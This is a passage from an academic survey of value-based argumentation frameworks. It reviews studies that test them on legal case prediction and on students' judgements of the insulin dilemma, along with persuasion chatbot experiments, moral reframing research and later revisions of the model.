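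A stronger test is to infer a ranking from some cases and use it to predict others. In *An empirical investigation of reasoning with legal cases through theory construction*, Chorley and Bench-Capon (2005) tried this on 32 American trade secret disputes. They used a model related to VAFs, developed by Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor, which describes each case by a list of factors. Each factor favours one side and promotes one value. For example, the fact that a secret's owner took security measures favours the owner and promotes the value of making reasonable efforts to protect one's own interests. In this model, a court's decision for one side implies that the values on that side outrank those on the other.

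Chorley and Bench-Capon took 26 factors from an earlier program and grouped them under five values they chose themselves. They built three theories, each from at most four cases, and refined them on a set of 14. They then tested the theories on the other 18 cases, using several ways of comparing factors. The theories gave the wrong outcome or none in between 3 and 8 of the 18 cases.

This is a weak result. The plaintiff won 14 of those 18 cases, so someone who always guessed "plaintiff" would have made only 4 mistakes. Of the 24 versions that Chorley and Bench-Capon report, 4 made fewer.

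Performance improved when they turned the ranking into numerical weights and added up all the factors on each side. The theories then got between 1 and 5 of the 32 cases wrong, compared with 11 for always guessing "plaintiff". However, the 32 include the 14 used to build and refine the theories. Adding up weights also departs from the VAF, which compares two values at a time and in which several weaker considerations can never together outweigh a stronger one.

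Chorley and Bench-Capon built one theory by first ranking the five values and then finding cases to support that ranking. They later added the factors they had left out, placing each one only by the value it promotes. This reduced the theory's mistakes on the 18 new cases from 5 or 6 to 3 or 4, so the values helped to place factors that the theory had not used before. But the same step increased the mistakes of their most cautious theory in three of its four versions.

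In a second study, *AGATHA*, Chorley and Bench-Capon (2006) described a program that builds such theories automatically. It plays both sides of a lawsuit, citing precedents and pointing out how they differ from the current case, and each move adds to a theory. When it searched every possible sequence of moves with six or eight precedents, its best theories explained 30 or 31 of 33 trade-secrets cases.

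Chorley and Bench-Capon compare this with IBP, a leading prediction program that was right in 91.4 per cent of 187 cases. The percentages are similar, but AGATHA chose its theories partly by how well they explained the same 33 cases. Its score therefore measures fit to known decisions and does not show how well it would predict new ones.

AGATHA also produced a different explanation of *Young*. In it, economic activity outranks the wish to reduce litigation, which is why Keeble won. But Hitchens was earning his living too, so economic activity favours both fishermen, and the wish to reduce litigation decides the case for Hitchens. This explanation does not use the role of the courts. The explanation of a decision depends on which values the modeller starts with, even when a program produces it.

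### Arguing about the ranking itself

The 2003 paper takes each audience's ranking of values as given, and in a footnote sets aside the possibility of arguing for one. Lawyers do argue about which values should take priority. In *Argumentation in legal reasoning*, Bench-Capon, Prakken and Sartor imagine a plaintiff who was hunting for a living and had not yet caught the animal. The plaintiff relies on *Keeble* and says it should prevail because it promotes economic activity. The defendant relies on *Pierson* and replies that it protects legal certainty. The two then dispute which value matters more.

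Modgil and Bench-Capon add such disputes to the model by treating a preference between values as an argument. Barbeyrac's argument that a hunter need not seize the animal attacks the rule that pursuit is not enough. The preference "clear law ranks above useful activity" cancels that attack without attacking Barbeyrac's argument itself. The opposite preference cancels attacks in the other direction. The two preferences also attack each other, and further arguments can support one preference by cancelling the other's attack on it. In *Pierson*, for example, the majority could argue that clarity should come first because a clear rule leads to fewer lawsuits.

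Modgil and Bench-Capon then show how to turn this layered structure back into one of Dung's frameworks. Wherever A attacks B, they add two arguments, "A is not acceptable" and "A defeats B". A attacks the first, the first attacks the second, and the second attacks B. A preference that cancels the attack now attacks "A defeats B". They prove that the original arguments keep their status, so methods designed for Dung's frameworks still work.

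This solves a problem in the earlier dialogue games, where defenders sometimes had to declare a ranking even when every audience accepted their claim. In the three-argument insulin case, the defender says that Hal may take the insulin, and the opponent objects that it is Carla's property. The defender replies that life ranks above property, and the opponent answers that property ranks above life. The defender then withdraws the preference and argues instead that Hal will replace the insulin. The opponent could attack this argument only with one from life, which fails because the opponent has just ranked property above life, so the defender wins without committing to any ranking.

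Arguments about rankings may not end in agreement. If the framework includes every possible ranking as an argument, each one attacks all the others. People can give reasons for preferring one ranking, but others can attack those reasons too. Someone still has to choose a ranking, and in court that is the judge.

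## Testing the model on people

Bench-Capon offers his model as a standard for which arguments people should accept, given how they rank their values. If people reason differently, that does not by itself refute the model, just as mistakes in arithmetic do not refute arithmetic. But Atkinson and Bench-Capon also describe its underlying concepts as "reflected in everyday human reasoning", and the advice to argue from the listener's values is useful only if listeners respond roughly as the model predicts.

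Tests could check whether people accept the arguments that they should accept according to the model. A separate question is whether fitting arguments to a listener's values changes the listener's mind. In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken similarly distinguishes how well an argument holds up against all the others from how well it persuades. How well it holds up can be calculated from the arguments, but he regards persuasiveness as a psychological matter, which calls for tests on people.

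### The insulin case with students

In *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*, Bodanza and Freidin (2023) report four experiments with university students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina, who had no background in logic or argumentation theory. In the first experiment, 64 students read the insulin case with four arguments: necessity, ownership, replacement and poverty. They said which values each argument promotes, which value matters more, which arguments defeat which, and which arguments win.

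Almost all of the 64 students (94%) tied the ownership argument to property alone, as Bench-Capon does. He also labels the replacement argument "property", but only one student tied it to property alone. The others chose life (38%), both values (31%) or neither (30%). Bodanza and Freidin suggest that some chose life because replacing the insulin defends the argument for saving a life. Only three students gave every argument exactly one value, as the model requires.

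Bodanza and Freidin built a framework from each student's answers and compared its accepted set with the arguments the student had picked as winners. The VAF predicted 69.6% of these judgements. A simpler rule, which ignores attacks and depends only on whether an argument promotes the preferred value, predicted 71.9%. The confidence intervals overlap, so the experiment does not show which predicts better.

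Neither score is impressive, because the students largely agreed with one another. Of the students, 67% supported the replacement argument and 59% the necessity argument, compared with 25% for ownership and about 1% for poverty. A guess that every student would accept the first two arguments and reject the other two would have been right 75% of the time. That guess relies on knowing the results, so the comparison is not fair, but it suggests that the models explained little about why students differed.

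The model's prediction clearly fails for the poverty argument. Nothing attacks this argument in Bench-Capon's four-argument version, so every audience should accept it, yet almost nobody did. The second experiment suggests why. Bodanza and Freidin asked 62 students to write down any important argument that was missing, and 19 wrote an argument or comment. Eleven of those objected to the poverty argument or insisted on replacing the insulin. Several pointed out that Carla might need the insulin herself. One used the danger to Carla's life to attack the poverty argument directly, an attack that is missing even from Bench-Capon's six-argument version. These students were considering arguments that the diagram leaves out, so their answers are stronger evidence against the diagram than against the model.

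The order of the two predictors also reversed in the second experiment, where the VAF scored 69.4% and value preference alone scored 62.9%. The VAF's score covers only the 45 students who gave each argument at most one value. Students in this experiment rated life and property separately on a ten-point scale, whereas those in the first had compared them directly. Bodanza and Freidin think this made the value preferences less reliable, because people sometimes rate one thing higher but choose the other.

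Dung's framework, which does not include values, scored 68.5% in the same experiment, almost as high as the VAF. This may be because students already weighed their values when asked whether one argument defeated another, so applying the ranking afterwards added little.

The labels also depended on how the researchers asked for them. In the first experiment, students picked from a list of options, and 11% tied the poverty argument to life alone. In the second, they ticked boxes in a table, and 69% did so.

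### Accepting both an argument and its attacker

The third experiment used a simpler dispute with two arguments. The first is that a defendant should be convicted because the evidence shows that he was responsible for the crime. The second is that the evidence cannot be used to convict him because it was illegally obtained. Of the 56 students, 70% saw the second argument as an attack on the first, and 18% saw the first as an attack on the second.

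If the objection attacks the case for conviction and not the reverse, every audience should accept the objection. An audience that ranks evidence above legality should also accept the case for conviction. But the largest group of students, 45%, chose only the case for conviction, while 27% chose only the objection and 14% chose both.

Bodanza and Freidin focus on 27 students who labelled the arguments as expected and did not rank legality above evidence. The model predicted the answers of 6 (22%). A rival hypothesis is that two arguments remain in conflict even when an attack fails, so people will not accept both. It fitted the answers of 23 (85%).

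This comparison favours the rival hypothesis, which is counted as correct for anyone who chose one argument or neither. Bodanza and Freidin first state a stricter version, in which people who rank evidence first will choose only the case for conviction, and people who rank the values equally will choose only the objection. By their figures, this version makes 13 correct predictions out of 27, or 48%, which is still more than twice the model's score.

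The wording of the question may explain part of the mismatch. The students had to say which argument they would accept "as the winner". Someone who puts evidence first could grant that the illegality is a real objection without calling it the winner, and acceptance in the model requires only granting it. But the wording does not explain the answers of the students who ranked the two values equally. The model predicts that they will choose only the objection, but five of them did so, while nine chose only the case for conviction.

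The example is also hard for the model. In the dispute over university funding, someone can accept that higher taxes are a drawback and still want to spend the money. But in this example, anyone who accepts that the evidence cannot be used has no reason left to convict. The students who refused to accept both arguments were arguably right, and the model mistakenly treats a ban on using a reason as a drawback to be weighed.

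Treating the two arguments as attacking each other would remove much of the mismatch between the model and the students' answers. An audience that ranks evidence first would then accept only the case for conviction, as most students with that ranking did. Bodanza and Freidin suggest that the students may have seen the arguments this way but misunderstood the question about attacks.

Bench-Capon draws attacks according to how people would naturally intend the arguments. His example has two arguments about Kerry, that she can fly because she is a bird and that she cannot fly because she is a kiwi. The conclusions contradict each other, but he draws an attack only from the second to the first. He also drew the insulin case as a line of attacks in one paper and as a ring in another. This freedom makes the model hard to test, since a modeller can often redraw a dispute to fit people's answers.

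In the fourth experiment, 74 students judged two versions of a three-argument criminal case. The versions had the same structure, but the objection to illegally obtained evidence helped the defendant in one and hurt him in the other. Under the model, every audience should accept this objection in both versions, but fewer than 40% of the students did. Some students weighted the values differently in the two versions, usually in a way that favoured the defendant. The differences in which arguments students accepted were too small to rule out chance.

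All four experiments used students from one city and only a few scenarios. Lawyers, who learn when a court must exclude evidence, might have responded differently in the third experiment. Bodanza and Freidin also cite contrary evidence on joint acceptance, from a study by Rosenfeld and Kraus in which a significant share of people accepted arguments that conflict with each other. Rosenfeld and Kraus thought people did this partly to appear impartial.

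### Whether tailored arguments persuade

Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion*, tested a chatbot that argued with British adults about whether to abolish £9,000 university tuition fees. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from −3 to 3, and the chatbot argued for the opposite side. Participants chose their objections from a menu, the chatbot replied with counterarguments, and participants then rated their opinion again.

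One version of the chatbot picked its counterarguments at random. The other tailored them, using estimates of which arguments a participant would believe and which concerns, such as student finances or fairness, mattered most to them. This version used data from 110 other people to predict each participant's ranking of these concerns from their personality and background, rather than asking them for it. Before each reply, it simulated 1,000 ways the conversation might continue and chose the reply that scored best.

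Opinions moved towards the chatbot's side by an average of 0.162 points in the 126 tailored dialogues and 0.139 in the 119 untailored ones. Only the tailored change was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. This does not show that tailoring worked better, which would require a significant difference between the two changes. They differed by only 0.023 points on a six-point range. With tailoring, slightly more people moved towards the chatbot's side (52% against 49%), but slightly more also moved away from it (41% against 37%).

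In some dialogues the chatbot answered every objection the participant raised. It had won these arguments under Dung's conditions, yet opinions moved by only 0.165 points with tailoring and 0.203 without. In Bench-Capon's dialogue game, a challenger who runs out of replies must accept the claim, but these participants were free to keep their opinions, and most changed them little.

The tailored chatbot also modelled beliefs, so the study does not isolate the effect of values. Hadoux and colleagues describe an earlier study of 100 people in which a system that chose its arguments by concerns alone was more persuasive than one that chose at random. That study comes closer to testing Bench-Capon's advice, since he regards concerns as playing the same role as values.

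Psychologists have studied a related technique called moral reframing, in which a speaker presents a position in terms of the audience's moral values. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, report that reframed messages have generally changed attitudes more than other messages. They also asked 249 American liberals about using the technique themselves. Those who objected were concerned about their integrity. Christie would face the same difficulty in arguing that Hal must replace the insulin.

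Recent results are less encouraging. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, repeated an experiment from the 2016 paper *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, which had framed environmental appeals in terms of conservative values. In two new studies, such appeals did not close the gap between liberals and conservatives. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* describes an earlier experiment in which reframing moved both groups towards liberal positions but only conservatives towards conservative ones. Fit with the audience's values cannot explain that difference alone.

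These studies do not test Bench-Capon's rule directly. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) point out that reframing research has matched messages to the values people presumably hold given their politics. In Bench-Capon's model, the speaker has to find out how the individual listener ranks values and then answer that listener's objections.

*Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) comes closer to real exchanges by studying an online forum where people invite others to change their minds. It uses language models to identify the values that participants express. Persuasion was associated with closer alignment between the two sides' values. But the study is observational, so speakers may have succeeded because they already shared the other side's outlook, not because they adapted their arguments to it.

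### Revising the model

The students' answers suggest letting an argument promote several values. Other researchers had already extended VAFs in this way, as *An Extension-based Approach for Computing and Verifying Preferences in Abstract Argumentation* (2024) notes. In Bodanza and Freidin's version, an attack fails only if the attacked argument promotes some value that the audience prefers to every value the attacking argument promotes.

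This fits the replacement argument better but loses one of the original model's main advantages. Suppose two arguments attack each other, one promoting life and property and the other only life. If an audience ranks life first, neither argument has a value that outranks life, so both attacks succeed. The audience can then accept either argument and has no basis for choosing between them. Bench-Capon's proof that each audience has exactly one accepted set no longer applies, even though the two arguments promote different sets of values.

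A second version replaces the ranking with numbers:

> strength(X) = the sum, over all values v, of (how far X promotes v) × (how important v is)

An attack now fails only if the attacked argument is stronger than its attacker. Suppose an audience rates equality at 8 and enterprise at 6. A small tax rise promotes equality to degree 0.2, so the argument for it has a strength of 1.6. The objection promotes enterprise to degree 0.5, so it has a strength of 3 and defeats the argument for the tax rise. In the original model, the objection would fail.

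In the second experiment, both revised versions predicted 67.7% of judgements, slightly less than the original's 69.4%, but unlike the original, they also cover the students who saw several values in one argument. The numbers in that test came only from the importance ratings, because the students did not say how far each argument promotes a value.

In *Audiences and Argument Strength*, a short paper from 2021, Bench-Capon goes further and says that describing an audience by its values alone is an oversimplification. People also differ in which authorities they respect and how much risk they will take. Some would rather avoid harming a lesser value than promote a greater one. These considerations can conflict within the same person, and which one prevails may change from day to day. One could combine them into a single set of weights, but the weights would hold only for one audience on one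 occasion.

He illustrates this with *Furman v Georgia*, the 1972 death penalty case in which all nine justices of the US Supreme Court wrote opinions. Justice Marshall thought precedent should give way to changing values, while Chief Justice Burger wanted to follow an earlier decision whatever the values involved. A ranking of values cannot express their disagreement, which was about whether values or authority should decide the case.

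This account is more realistic but harder to test. If we can tell which consideration mattered most to a person only from their choice, and the most important consideration can change each time, almost any choice is consistent with the account. A useful test would have to measure the person's values, trusted authorities and attitude to risk before they choose.

*CAVA*, a 2026 workshop paper by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, builds changes of circumstance into the model, using a framework that is an alternative to VAFs rather than a development of them. In the paper's example of a garden sprinkler, watering the plants normally takes priority over saving water. When it rains, the framework drops that priority, and leaving the sprinkler off satisfies both values. The paper does not test the framework on people.

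Values can also affect which arguments people are willing to make. Zurek, Wyner and Bench-Capon (2024), in *Values and Factor Ascription Arguments*, use this to help explain why judges who agree on an outcome may still give different reasons for it. Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, build the idea into a system that represents the premises and rules inside each argument. Each person sets a minimum level for each value, excludes any premise that falls below one of these levels, and argues for its opposite. For example, someone may agree that killing half of humanity would prevent overpopulation but refuse to treat this as a legitimate argument.

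Representing the premises and rules inside arguments also helps determine the direction of attacks, which leaves the modeller less freedom in drawing the arrows. If two arguments use rules that allow exceptions and have opposite conclusions, each attacks the other. If the conclusion of one argument contradicts a premise of the other, or is that the other's rule does not apply, the attack can run one way only. But by these criteria the objection to the illegal evidence is a one-way attack, so they do not explain the students' answers.

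Wallner and colleagues also examine what happens when people accept the same claim for different reasons. They show that the set of arguments everyone accepts may lack the arguments needed to defend it, because each person relies on a defence that the others reject. The same is true of the three-argument insulin case, where the necessity argument is the only one both audiences accept. The audiences therefore agree on what Hal may do but not on why.
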